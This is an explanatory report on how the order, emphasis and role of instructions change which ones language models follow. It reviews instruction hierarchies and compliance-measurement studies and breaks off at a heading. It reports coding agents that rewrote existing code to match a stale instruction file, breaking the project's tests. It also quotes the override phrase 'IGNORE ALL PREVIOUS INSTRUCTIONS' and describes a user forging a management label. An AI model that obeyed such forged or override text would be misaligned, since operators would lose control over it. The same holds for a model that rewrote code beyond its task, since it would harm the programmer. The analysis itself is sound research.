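# How position, emphasis and source skew which instructions a language model follows

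## What it means to weigh instructions wrongly

A large language model is a program that writes text, and people steer it mostly by giving it instructions in ordinary language. A company that builds a product on a model writes standing rules for it, sometimes dozens, and each user then adds requests. Which of these instructions the model follows depends partly on things that should not matter, such as where a rule appears in a list or whether it is in capitals.

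In an invented example, a museum uses a model to answer visitors' questions on its website and gives it three rules: answer in English, keep every answer under 100 words, and end with the opening hours. A visitor asks what a child who likes ships should see, and wants a numbered list of at least 300 words. The *prompt* is all the text the model receives before it replies, including the museum's rules and the visitor's request. The museum's rules are in the *system message*, where a developer or operator sets standing rules (called the developer message for some models). The visitor's request is in a user message. Each checkable requirement on the reply is a *constraint*, and the museum and the visitor have set five. No reply can be both under 100 words and at least 300 words long, so the best possible reply meets four of the five.

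A text's *role* is the type of message that carries it: system, user, or tool. Tool messages carry output from programs that the model has called. A *label* is wording inside the text about who wrote it. If the visitor types "Note from the museum's management" above his request, he adds a label, but the text's role is still user.

Software joins the messages into one sequence, inserts markers that show where each message begins and what role it has, and splits the sequence into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The model passes this sequence through many layers of computation. In most current designs, the central step in a layer is *attention*, by which the model draws on earlier text. For the token at position i, the model computes a score s(i,j) for every token j up to that point and turns the scores into weights, w(i,j) = exp(s(i,j)) / Σ exp(s(i,k)), where the sum is over all positions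 k up to i. The weights are positive, add up to one, and determine how much each of these tokens contributes to what the model computes at position i. The scores depend on the tokens themselves and usually also on how far apart they are, so the same rule can contribute differently at the top of a prompt than at the end. Nothing in this calculation gives the museum's rules priority over the visitor's. The role markers are tokens too, and they affect which instructions the model follows only to the extent that training has taught it to use them.

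### Compatible and conflicting instructions

A set of instructions is *compatible* if one reply can satisfy all of them, and *conflicting* if no single reply can. Suppose the museum wants ten items, at least 15 words per item, and fewer than 100 words in total. Any two of these instructions are compatible, but ten items of that length would need at least 150 words, so a tester who checks the instructions only in pairs will miss the conflict. Some conflicts also depend on the situation. "Answer in English" and "answer in the visitor's language" are compatible until someone writes in Portuguese.

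When instructions are compatible, the model should follow all of them. The usual measure is the *compliance rate*, the share of replies that satisfy a given instruction, which should ideally be 100% for each instruction in any order. Suppose a model ends 95 of 100 replies with the museum's opening hours when that rule comes first in the system message, but only 80 when it comes last. The museum wants the same thing in both cases and the model can evidently do it, so the 15 additional failures are errors regardless of whose instructions should take priority. Better compliance with earlier instructions, as in this example, is called *primacy*, and better compliance with later ones is called *recency*.

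The one exception is when the order is part of the instruction's meaning. "Summarise the wall text, then translate it" is a different task from "translate the wall text, then summarise it", so a model should treat them differently.

A low compliance rate alone does not show bias either. If the museum adds forty more rules, the model may follow each one less often simply because it has more to handle at once, which is called a higher *load*. A model that follows every rule 70% of the time, regardless of the rule's position, is unreliable but unaffected by order.

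Conflicting instructions are harder to judge because the model cannot follow them all. Suppose one person gives two incompatible word limits and the model follows the later one in 90 of 100 replies. An even split is not necessarily correct, so the 40-point difference from it does not establish a harmful recency bias. If the agreed rule is that a later instruction replaces an earlier one, the model was wrong in the other ten replies, whereas if the rule favours the earlier instruction, it was wrong in ninety. Without a rule, the figure shows how often the model follows the later instruction but cannot show whether doing so is a mistake. Similarly, when the sources of the instructions differ, as when the museum and the visitor disagree about length, favouring the museum is an error only if the rule favours the visitor or treats the two as equals.

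A *salience bias* is a change in compliance caused by a feature of presentation that gives no good reason to follow one instruction over another. If instructions are compatible and the model can manage them all, there is never a good reason to drop one. The rules that developers publish for their own models are one possible source for what counts as a good reason when instructions conflict.

### Published rules for conflicts

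Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) report in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that leading AI developers around the world have begun to publish descriptions of how they intend their models to behave, but that there is little independent guidance for writing them. Each developer therefore sets its own standard, and anyone judging a model has to say which standard they are using.

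The core of OpenAI's *Model Spec* is a "chain of command", which *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a framework for deciding which instructions apply when OpenAI, developers and users want different things. This is an *instruction hierarchy*, a rule that ranks sources so that the higher one wins a conflict. The October 2025 version has these ranks, from top to bottom:

| Authority level | Where the instruction comes from |
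|---|---|
| Root | Fixed sections of the Model Spec |
| System | Other sections of the Spec, and messages from OpenAI |
| Developer | Messages from whoever builds the application, and some defaults in the Spec |
| User | Messages from the end user, and some defaults in the Spec |
| Guideline | Weak defaults in the Spec, which context alone can override |
| No authority | Tool output, the model's own earlier messages, quoted or untrusted text |

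OpenAI reserves the word "system" for its own messages, so the museum's rules would count as developer instructions. The model should first gather every candidate instruction from the Spec itself and from the plain, unquoted text of system, developer and user messages. Each candidate has the authority of the section or message that contains it. The model should then discard a candidate if it conflicts with the letter or implied intent of a higher instruction, if a later message at the same level supersedes it, or if there is reason to suspect a mistake. It should follow the instructions that remain.

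Under this procedure, the museum's 100-word limit overrides the visitor's request for 300 words, but he still gets his numbered list because no higher-ranked instruction rules it out. A model that answered in one short paragraph would have followed the ranking but failed to meet a compatible request. The visitor's fake note from the management carries no extra authority, because authority depends on the message's role, which the application sets outside the message text. Capital letters don't add authority either. OpenAI gives "IGNORE ALL PREVIOUS INSTRUCTIONS" as an example of lower-level text that should not affect how the model interprets higher-level principles.

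When two instructions have equal authority, the later one wins, but OpenAI words this rule in two ways. In the summary, the model is exempt from an instruction that conflicts with "a later instruction at the same authority". In the detailed rule, the later instruction must be in a later *message*. The two wordings give the same result when a user writes twice, but not when one message contains both instructions. For example, the museum's system message has "write one paragraph" on line 4 and "write two paragraphs" on line 31. Line 31 wins under the summary, but the detailed rule doesn't settle the conflict because both lines are in the same message. A tester who puts two clashing instructions in a single message and counts every preference for the first as an error is therefore relying on the summary's looser wording.

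According to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier version of the Spec resolved conflicts between instructions of the same rank by first favoring explicit instructions over implicit ones, and only then favoring later instructions over earlier ones.

OpenAI replaced the 2025 text of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that models increasingly need to understand people's intentions and values as well as interpret the specific instructions they receive. It reorganised the Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the section on that value now contains an updated chain of command and a new part on how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's picture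 of what people want.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions and judged the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". He also found a longer discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of an instruction, and new guidance that a user's history may shape a reply but not override the details of the present request. The ranks are therefore probably current. However, OpenAI may have changed the wording of the clauses about later messages, so it is safest to cite the rule on order as it stood in October 2025.

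Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's Constitution*, which the company treats as the final authority on its vision for its Claude models. It names the parties that give Claude instructions: Anthropic itself, operators (the businesses and developers that build on Claude) and users. Anthropic wrote it for its general-access models, and some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. Whether a Claude model has resolved a conflict wrongly depends on this document, so a tester who scores Claude by OpenAI's ranks learns only how far Claude agrees with OpenAI.

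Anthropic and OpenAI both treat their documents as aims. Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution. Cornelißen (2026), in the German trade press article *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, notes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" and adds that only practical use can show how closely they do. Models do break the ranking of sources in experiments, and a published hierarchy is no evidence that a model follows it.

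Obeying an instruction file can also cause trouble. Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, studied coding agents, which are models with tools for reading and changing a programmer's files. Programmers often give these agents an instruction file describing the project's conventions, and these files go out of date. Wu built 40 small projects in which the file and the existing code disagreed, for instance about whether the program should report its activity with print statements or through a logging system. Two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, then added a feature to each project. They followed the stale file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the disagreement in 79 of 80 runs but still followed the file. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI also rewrote the existing code to match the file, and the project's own tests then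 failed in 17 of those 20.

Wu attributes this to rank. The file reaches the model as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output, which models are trained to rank lower. The agents' choice is defensible under the 2025 Model Spec, which gives tool output no authority. But the Spec also tells the model to set aside an instruction it suspects is mistaken, and a codebase that consistently does something else is at least a hint of a mistake. The agents may instead have preferred the file's explicit convention to the code's implicit one, regardless of role. Separating these two explanations would require a test that delivers the same sentence in both roles.

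Wu tested a remedy by adding one sentence to the user's instruction file that gave existing code precedence. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the rewrites stopped. Since the agents could follow the code once they were given a rule to do so, it is hard to attribute their earlier behaviour to a failure to notice the code. They were applying a ranking that did not suit the case.

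### When order and emphasis carry information

The words "no good reason" matter in the definition of salience bias, because order is sometimes a good reason to favor one instruction over another. Suppose the visitor reads his numbered list and writes, "Put that in one paragraph instead." People write a later message knowing what they wrote before, so a contradiction is strong evidence that they have changed their minds, and a model that kept producing lists would be making a mistake.

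That evidence covers only what the visitor contradicted. If he had asked at the outset for gallery numbers, he still wants them, and a model that drops them because they belong to an older message gives too much weight to recency. If he asks again for 300 words, his request still ranks below the museum's limit, even though it is newer. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, when it is unclear whether a user has changed the subject, the model should lean towards assuming that the earlier context still matters, while considering cues such as the time between messages.

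Always following the latest message can also defeat the writer's purpose. A user might begin a quiz by saying, "Don't give me the answer until I have guessed three times, even if I beg," and then beg after one guess. He wrote the first instruction for this situation, so a good reading of his intent favours the older message.

Two employees may have edited the system message with "write one paragraph" on line 4 and "write two paragraphs" on line 31 in different months, each putting the new rule beside others on the same topic. Line 31 could therefore be the newer rule or the older one. One way to check whether order matters is to imagine the two instructions swapped and ask whether the writer would then have wanted something different. The answer is clearly yes for the visitor who changed his mind, but probably no for the museum's list, where a model that reliably picks the last line is responding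 to position alone. A developer may still adopt "the last line wins" as a convention to make the model's behavior predictable. The model should then follow the last line because of that convention, and writers need to know about it.

*Emphasis* means capitals, bold type, words such as MUST, or claims of urgency or rank, added to an instruction without changing its content. It too can be informative. Suppose the museum writes, "IMPORTANT: never describe a gallery as step-free unless the list below confirms it." The word "IMPORTANT" is there because a wrong answer could leave a visitor in a wheelchair stranded at a staircase. If the model can't follow every instruction, because there are too many or because this one conflicts with another of the museum's rules, it should prioritize the step-free rule.

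If a model can follow all its instructions at once, emphasising one should not reduce compliance with the others. Suppose that emphasising the step-free rule raises compliance with it from 90% to 99% but lowers compliance with the opening hours from 90% to 80%. The increase corrects a shortfall that should not have existed, but the decrease is harmful because the museum never said that the opening hours had become optional. An experiment that reports only compliance with the emphasised instruction would miss this decrease.

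A model can also apply an emphatic instruction too broadly. If it followed the step-free rule by refusing every question about the building, it would be treating the forceful wording as if it widened the rule. Emphasis also shows only the priorities of the person who typed it. When the visitor writes "URGENT, 300 words", he shows that he cares a great deal about length, which was already clear, but the museum's limit still outranks his request.

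If the museum marks every one of its rules IMPORTANT, the mark gives no information about which rules are critical. Suppose one rule in five is critical, and the writer marks 90% of the critical rules but only 10% of the ordinary ones. A mark is then nine times as likely on a critical rule as on an ordinary one, so seeing it raises the odds that a rule is critical from 1:4 to 9:4, a probability of about 69%. If the writer marks every rule, a mark is equally likely on both kinds, and the probability stays at 20%.

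The same calculation applies to the order of instructions. In a conversation, a later contradiction is far more likely if the writer has changed his mind than if he has not, so the model should shift strongly toward the later instruction. In a list that several people have edited by topic, the newer of two conflicting rules may be nearly as likely to appear first as last, so the model should give their order very little weight.

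If the museum emphasizes every rule, the model may still infer that the museum regards the whole task as delicate, and could sensibly take more care throughout. But the emphasis gives it no reason to favor one rule over another, because their relative importance is unchanged. So if two of the rules conflict, and the model's choice between them changes when the museum adds the same emphatic word to both, the change is a salience bias.

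## How the weight of an instruction is measured

To find out whether presentation changes compliance, a tester has to keep the wording of the instructions fixed and change only how they are presented. This takes some care because most changes to a prompt alter several things at once.

### Baselines and swapped orders

A tester should first give the model each instruction alone. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, always supplied a title when that was its only constraint, but kept to a required number of sentences in only 73% of replies. If the sentence rule then loses to another instruction, it may simply be harder to follow. To avoid this problem, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, built their conflicts from constraints that models can usually meet, such as writing at least 300 words versus fewer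 than 50. Given one constraint at a time, the six models they tested complied in 74.8% to 90.8% of replies.

It also helps to know what the model does when given neither instruction. A model that writes in English by default satisfies "answer in English" whether or not the instruction influences it. For this reason, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) left formatting instructions out of one of their counts in *Position, Role or Label?*

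A tester can separate the effect of an instruction's order from the effect of its content by swapping the order of two conflicting instructions. In an invented example, a museum's system message contains rule A ("write one paragraph") and rule B ("write two paragraphs"). The tester sends 100 visitors' questions with A first and the same 100 with B first, and every reply follows one of the two rules.

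| Order | A wins | B wins | The first rule wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| B, then A | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Average | 60% | 40% | 70% |

Averaged over both orders, the model follows rule A in 60% of replies, which measures its preference for A's content. Averaged over both rules, it follows the one that comes first in 70% of replies. Compared with an even split, A's content adds 10 points, while coming first adds 20 and coming second subtracts 20. The model therefore follows A in 50 + 10 + 20 = 80% of replies when A comes first and 50 + 10 − 20 = 40% when it comes second.

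A tester who ran only the first order would see A win 80% of replies but couldn't tell why. The model might strongly prefer single paragraphs regardless of order, or it might strongly favour the first instruction regardless of what it asks for. In the second order, A would still win 80% of replies if the model preferred single paragraphs, but only 20% if it favoured the first instruction.

Swapping the order of two conflicting instructions can still miss an effect of position. If the model follows instruction A in 99% of replies in both orders, A may be too strong for order to change the outcome, and a more evenly matched pair might show a large effect.

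Geng and colleagues measure the preference for content with a score they call constraint bias, (R_A − R_B) / (R_A + R_B). R_A and R_B are the shares of replies that follow each constraint, averaged over both orders. The score is 0 when the model has no preference and 1 or −1 when it always follows the same constraint. The museum's rules would score 0.2. In the six real models the score was often above 0.5 or below −0.5, so the model followed one constraint more than three times as often as the other. All six favoured lowercase over capitals, for example. A tester who always put the lowercase rule first would have mistaken some of that preference for primacy.

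A list of ten instructions can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, too many to test them all. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, shuffled the ten instructions in each of their 538 prompts, which stops one type of instruction from always getting the best position. To measure the effect of position, however, the tester has to send the same list in several orders. Ten rotations are enough to put every instruction in every position once. The resulting counts can be used to calculate summary figures such as the ratio of errors late in the list to errors early in it.

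### Moving the same text between roles

A rule in the system message usually comes first, has the system role and reads like a policy. If the model ignores it, any of these three features could be the reason. Laddha and colleagues separated their effects by testing four versions of each conflict. The operator's line appeared either in the system message or, with its label unchanged, in a user message, and either before or after the opposing line. They kept the wording the same and rotated the options so that the operator requested each one about as often as the opposing side did.

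When a model has tools, even this design can't separate the effect of a policy's role from the effect of its distance to the tool descriptions. The chat format puts those descriptions in the system or developer message, so a policy in that message sits beside them, while the same policy in a user message comes after them.

The options must also be equally reasonable. If the task is to find what changed in a file and one of the competing instructions names a tool called read_diff, the model may choose that tool because it suits the job. Laddha and colleagues wrote tasks where all the tools did the same thing, and rejected any scenario where a model could identify the best option without looking at who had asked for it.

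### Enough different tasks

A result from one task may reflect the task more than the model. In *When Models Can't Follow*, Young, Gillins and Matthews (2025) gave 256 models the same twenty tests. The share of models that passed ranged from 2.7% on the hardest test to 80.1% on the easiest.

Sending the same task many times gives less information than sending many different tasks when replies to the same task tend to agree. Suppose a model's true compliance rate is 80%. With 100 different tasks, the standard error of the estimate is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. If ten tasks are sent ten times each and replies to the same task always agree, there are only ten independent observations, and the standard error is about 13 points. Laddha and colleagues used 1,080 scenarios, sent most of their trials three times, and calculated their margins of error by resampling whole scenarios.

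### Constraints met and replies that meet them all

When the instructions are compatible, testers use two different scores. Suppose there are m replies to prompts with n constraints each, and s(i,j) is 1 if reply i meets constraint j and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

- constraint-level score = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ s(i,j)
- reply-level score = (1/m) Σᵢ Πⱼ s(i,j)

The constraint-level score is the share of all constraints that the replies met. The reply-level score is the share of replies that met every constraint. Each reply's score is the product of its constraint scores, so one unmet constraint, which scores zero, makes the whole reply score zero.

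Harada and colleagues took 216 writing tasks and added between one and ten compatible constraints to each, all of which a program could check. The two scores soon moved apart:

| Model | 1 constraint, both scores | 5, constraint level | 5, reply level | 10, constraint level | 10, reply level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high reasoning effort) | 100% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 94% | 72% | 93% | 48% |
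| GPT-4o | 94% | 89% | 57% | 85% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80% | 65% | 8% | 55% | 0% |

GPT-4o's reply-level score fell by 73 points while its constraint-level score fell by only nine, largely because a reply passes only if it meets all ten constraints. If the model had still met each constraint 94% of the time, and its failures had been independent, only 54% of its replies (0.94¹⁰) would have met all ten. Its actual constraint-level score was 85%, and 0.85¹⁰ is about 20%, close to the 21% observed.

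The rates at which models follow each constraint alone are poor predictors of how well they follow longer lists. Harada and colleagues multiplied these rates to predict how often a reply would meet all ten constraints in a list, and the predictions were off by 34 points on average. When they instead multiplied the rates measured within the ten-constraint lists, the error fell to 2 points.

A constraint-level average can also hide the fact that a model almost never follows one of its instructions. In a second test, Harada and colleagues asked for short programs that followed up to six style rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its lines within 79 characters in 97% of replies when that was the only rule, but in 2% when there were five other rules. With all six rules, its constraint-level score was 80% and its reply-level score was 1%.

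To detect a salience bias, a tester needs to measure the compliance rate of each instruction separately. In the earlier museum example, emphasis raised compliance with the step-free rule and lowered compliance with the opening hours, but the average of the two fell only from 90% to 89.5%.

### Lists that grow harder as they grow longer

When a model's score falls as the list of instructions grows, the model may be losing track of instructions, or the instructions may have become harder to satisfy together. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) makes this ambiguity its main objection to existing tests. Limits on length, paragraphs, letter case and punctuation all apply to the same text, so every added rule leaves fewer replies that satisfy them all. Harada and colleagues removed outright contradictions, but the remaining rules still restrict one another in this way.

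Elder and colleagues tried to measure how much the instructions in a list conflict. They took every pair of instructions in the list, asked a model several times to follow just those two, and counted the replies that broke at least one. They then added up the counts and divided by the number of instructions in the list. This "conflict score" rose from 0.24 for lists of two to 2.03 for lists of ten, and they suggest that the rise partly explains why compliance falls as lists get longer.

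The score is higher in longer lists because each instruction has more others to clash with, one in a list of two and nine in a list of ten. Dividing the scores by that number gives 0.24 and 0.23, so the typical pair was no harder in the longer lists. This is expected, because Elder and colleagues made the shorter lists by deleting instructions at random. The score also counts failures on instructions that are hard by themselves, since it doesn't subtract a baseline for each instruction given alone.

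One remedy is to hold the list length constant. Laddha and colleagues replaced conflicting lines with harmless fillers of the same length, so that a list of eight instructions could contain one conflict or three. The additional conflicts had no clear effect on how often models carried out one of the conflicting options, though the test used only ten sets of instructions. Kutomanov instead prevents the instructions from interacting. The model copies meaningless text and replaces certain words according to a list of rules, each affecting only its own word. A model's "instruction capacity" is the number of rules it can apply at a chosen success rate.

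### When a model marks the replies

Many instructions, such as "be friendly", are beyond a simple program, so testers often ask another model to judge the replies. Harada and colleagues checked how well this works on constraints that a program can verify, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Constraints per prompt | Replies that passed the program | Replies that passed the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.574 | 0.815 |
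| 10 | 0.213 | 0.657 |

GPT-4o was probably grading its own replies, because the program's scores match those for GPT-4o's replies elsewhere in the paper. With ten constraints, the judge passed three times as many replies as the program did. The judge's scores also fell less as the list of constraints grew, by 16 points compared with 36 for the program's.

The judge seems to have passed about the same share of faulty replies as the list grew. Assuming it passed every correct reply, that share was about 57% at five constraints and 56% at ten. The gap widened because there were more faulty replies to pass. A judge with a constant error rate can therefore distort a comparison between any two conditions with different failure rates, such as short and long lists.

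Other judges have similar problems. Llama-3.3-70B, which Elder and colleagues used to detect broken instructions, was right 73% of the time. Kutomanov cites an experiment in which GPT-4o and Google's Gemini, used as judges, each gave higher scores to their own answers.

Checking programs make mistakes too, but testers can find and fix them. Kutomanov notes that the checker for IFEval, a widely used test of verifiable instructions, could fail to detect a required phrase if the model had added formatting marks to it. Laddha and colleagues tested their format checkers on 1,382 written replies, including deliberate near misses, before using them.

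### Replies that follow neither instruction

In the invented example, every reply followed A or B, but real models also refuse, ask questions or produce a mixture, such as a text half in capitals. Geng and colleagues therefore report three rates for each conflict between a system message and a user message: R1 for replies that follow only the system message's constraint, R2 for those that follow only the user's, and R3 for those that follow neither. They also calculate R1 / (R1 + R2), which excludes the replies that follow neither.

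The choice of denominator can change the conclusion. GPT-4o pointed out the conflict in 12% of its replies. Of these, 47.9% followed the system message's higher-ranked constraint, 0.7% followed the user's and 51.4% followed neither. Excluding the replies that followed neither raises the share that followed the system message from 47.9% to 99%.

The same thing happened with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model with publicly available weights. When Laddha and colleagues put the operator's line first, the model followed it in 62.9% of the replies that followed either instruction, but in only 34.6% of all usable replies. The model often took no action, usually asking instead for material it said was missing. The higher figure measures how often the operator's line prevails when the model acts, and the lower one measures how often an operator can expect compliance overall. A swap test can safely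 leave out the replies that take no action only if both orders produce them equally often and on the same kinds of tasks.

### Scores that fall when the wording changes

A measured preference may also hold for only one wording of a prompt. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote nine variants of each of the 541 prompts in IFEval and counted how often a model passed all ten versions. OpenAI's GPT-5 was the most reliable of the 46 models. It passed 95.9% of the original prompts but passed all ten versions of only 78.4%, a relative drop of 18.3%. The very small Qwen3-0.6B had the largest relative drop, 61.8%, from 58.0% to 22.2%.

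These figures overstate the effect of rewording alone. Only three of the nine variants are pure rewordings. Three add a constraint, and three change the task or the original constraint, for instance from at least 400 words to around 450. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rewordings in 90.4% of cases. Requiring success on every version also lowers the score even if no version is harder than the others, just as a reply-level score falls when constraints are added. A model that failed 4% of prompts in each version, but different prompts each time, would score much lower on this measure than on any single version.

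The wording of the prompts can reverse a comparison between models. Geng and colleagues tested models on conflicting instructions, first with short prompts and then with longer, more detailed ones that kept the same contradictions. With the short prompts, GPT-4o followed the system message's constraint in 47.0% of replies and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 20.3%. With the detailed prompts, GPT-4o fell to 35.8% and Claude rose to 41.0%.

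## The order of instructions that can all be followed

When all the rules in a system message are compatible, changing their order should not change how many of them a model follows, but for many models from 2023 to 2025 it does. Some models follow early instructions better and others follow late ones better. The size of the effect varies with the model, the task and the length of the list.

### Putting the hardest constraints first

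Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, gave six models the same lists of compatible constraints in different orders. The models were Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini, all from 2023 or 2024. The experiment paired each of 200 tasks, such as writing a story, with ten different sets of seven constraints. The constraints came from 25 types, such as length, language, keywords and punctuation. Each of the 2,000 lists appeared in 12 orders, for a total of 24,000 prompts. A program checked the replies. A second version used nine constraints.

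Seven constraints have 5,040 possible orders, so Zeng and colleagues needed a way to choose and describe the 12 they used. They ranked the constraints by difficulty, which they measured by how often the model met each type across the whole experiment. They then compared each order with the one that runs from hardest to easiest. A pair of constraints is concordant if the harder one comes first and discordant if the easier one does. A list of n constraints has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the index is:

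CDDI = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The Constraint Difficulty Distribution Index (CDDI) is 1 when the list runs from hard to easy, −1 when it runs from easy to hard, and close to 0 when hard and easy constraints are mixed. For example, four constraints A, B, C and D, from hardest to easiest, make six pairs. The order B, A, C, D reverses only the pair A and B, so the index is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The order D, B, C, A reverses five of the six pairs, so the index is (1 − 5)/6, or −0.67.

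Most of the models did better as the index rose. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B with seven constraints. It lists the types of constraint from hardest to easiest, as ranked by Zeng and colleagues. For the last two columns, the model received the constraints one at a time over several turns.

| Share met | One message, easy to hard | One message, hard to easy | Several turns, easy to hard | Several turns, hard to easy |
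|---|---|---|---|---|
| All constraints | 53.3% | 60.95% | 44.5% | 70.7% |
| Replies meeting all seven | 1.95% | 3.5% | 0.75% | 4.0% |
| Length | 27.5% | 30.0% | 62.6% | 44.1% |
| Language | 28.2% | 67.1% | 64.0% | 70.9% |
| Punctuation | 23.3% | 53.1% | 54.2% | 69.6% |
| Format | 71.1% | 78.0% | 21.6% | 81.4% |
| Keywords | 68.6% | 77.2% | 57.8% | 85.1% |
| Letter case | 49.6% | 59.2% | 62.5% | 64.4% |
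| Start and end | 62.9% | 57.4% | 10.8% | 72.6% |
| Content | 81.2% | 74.6% | 16.6% | 87.2% |

When all seven constraints were in one message, the hard-to-easy order raised the share of constraints met by almost 8 percentage points. The number of replies that met all seven rose from 39 to 70 out of 2,000, so even in the better order more than 96% of replies broke at least one constraint.

Compliance rose on average, but the effect varied widely by type of constraint. Compliance with language constraints, which require the whole reply to be in a given language, more than doubled. Compliance with content constraints, such as adding a postscript, fell by almost 7 points.

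The effect also varied between models. The gap between the two extreme orders was about 5 points for Qwen2.5 7B, while Llama 3 70B did clearly better with hard-to-easy order only when the list reached nine constraints.

Different orders can have the same index, so Zeng and colleagues tested whether such orders lead to similar results. They ran Llama 3 8B three times with different orders that all had an index of −0.05, and it met 56.0%, 55.5% and 56.9% of the constraints. These are averages over many lists, so results for a particular list could still depend on details that the index leaves out.

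### Why this is not the same as primacy

It is tempting to read the gain from hard-to-easy order as primacy, but moving a hard constraint forward also moves an easy one back. The average rises only if one of them gains more than the other loses. Two invented models, each with one hard and one easy constraint, show how far the two effects can come apart:

| | Hard constraint first | Hard constraint second | Easy constraint first | Easy constraint second |
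|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 50% | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| Model Q | 40% | 20% | 70% | 90% |

Model P has a clear primacy bias, but putting the hard constraint before the easy one doesn't raise its average compliance. With the hard constraint first, the model meets the hard one 50% of the time and the easy one 80%. With the easy constraint first, those rates are 40% and 90%. Each constraint is met 10 points more often in first place, so the average is 65% in both orders.

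Model Q averages 55% compliance in both places, so it has no overall preference for either. But it meets 65% of constraints in hard-to-easy order (40% in first place and 90% in second) and only 45% in easy-to-hard order (70% and 20%). A tester who looked only at compliance by place would conclude that order made no difference.

With a single message, the results for Llama 3 8B look partly like primacy. Language and punctuation constraints did much better when they came early, and content constraints did worse when they came late. However, keyword and letter-case constraints also improved under hard-to-easy order, which tends to put them later because they are in the easier half of the ranking.

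The results over several turns look more like recency. The user first gave the task and then added one constraint per message, and the program scored only the final reply. The average rose by 26 points, more than three times the gain with a single message. Much of this came from easy constraints that did far better when they arrived late. Compliance with content constraints rose from 16.6% to 87.2%, and compliance with constraints on how the reply starts and ends rose from 10.8% to 72.6%. Length constraints also did better late, but they are hard, so hard-to-easy order put them early and their compliance fell. The gains from hard-to-easy order therefore came mostly from early placement with a single message, but mostly from late placement over several turns.

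One possible reason is that each new request makes the model revise its previous reply, and some revisions undo earlier work. Suppose a visitor to the museum's website asks for a postscript and then asks for the whole answer in French and under 50 words. The model has to rewrite everything, and it may drop the postscript. If the visitor asks for the postscript last, adding it doesn't change the language but can push the answer over the word limit. This explanation would fit the gains for content and the losses for length, though the experiment did not test it.

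Other models besides Llama 3 8B also showed the larger effect over several turns. All six models met roughly 10 points more of the constraints in hard-to-easy order, and both Llama 3 models gained about 25.

### Models that lean in opposite directions

A more direct way to look for primacy or recency is to shuffle the instructions and compare compliance at each place in the list. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer* by asking models to write a sentence containing between 3 and 20 required words. They used 100 sets of words for each list length, shuffled them and ran the test 20 times. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B were more likely to include words from early in the list, whereas Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B were more likely to include late ones.

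However, the paper contradicts itself about Llama 3 8B. It describes that model's share of included words as falling from the first position to the last, which would be primacy. Therefore, only the Llama 2 7B results support the finding that models differ in direction.

Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, found a similar split with more realistic instructions. They asked seven models for marketing emails, product reviews, help-page entries and internal memos, with up to 20 constraints from a pool of 21. Their 4,000 prompts used every constraint about equally often at each list length and, as far as possible, at each position in the list. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 8B and DeepSeek-R1 8B followed early constraints better, while Mixtral 8x7B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed late ones better.

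The scoring method makes the primacy effect less certain than the recency effect. Each place's score is the compliance rate of the constraint at that place, averaged over all lists long enough to include that place. The score for the first place therefore includes lists of every length, while the score for the twentieth includes only the longest lists, where compliance may be lower at every place.

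Suppose a model follows 99% of instructions in a list of one, 98% in a list of two, and so on down to 80% in a list of twenty, and position makes no difference. Averaged across the lists, its score would still be 89.5% for the first position and 80% for the twentieth, because only the longest list has a twentieth position. Some of the primacy in the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models may therefore come from list length. List length also lowers the scores for late positions, so a model that scores higher there probably does favour them.

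Gemini's and Claude's scores also rose sharply at the 19th place and fell sharply at the 20th. If the prompts were spread evenly over the list lengths, the score for the 20th place is based on only about 200 replies. Some constraints were also much harder than others. When asked, for example, Gemini organised text into lists 42% of the time but answered in JSON, a structured data format, almost every time. A few more hard constraints in one place could produce swings like these, so the swings are weak evidence that the next-to-last line of a prompt is special.

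Elder and colleagues looked for a position effect in their shuffled lists of up to ten instructions and found "no consistent relationship" across five open models. Instructions in the middle generally did no worse than those at either end. This counts against a possibility they had considered, that longer lists do worse because more of their instructions are in the middle.

The null result conflicts with Purpura and colleagues' findings less than it seems to. Both groups' tests included Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. Purpura and colleagues found primacy in both Llama models and recency in Mixtral, so they also found no consistent effect of order across models.

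The analysis could also have missed a small effect. Given ten instructions, Llama 3.3 70B followed 66% of them. With 538 prompts, the standard error for a single place is about 2 percentage points, so two places would have to differ by almost 6 points for the difference to be clearly more than chance. A model like the invented Model Q, which does better with hard instructions first but equally well on average at each place, would show no position effect in this analysis.

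### Lists of up to 500 instructions

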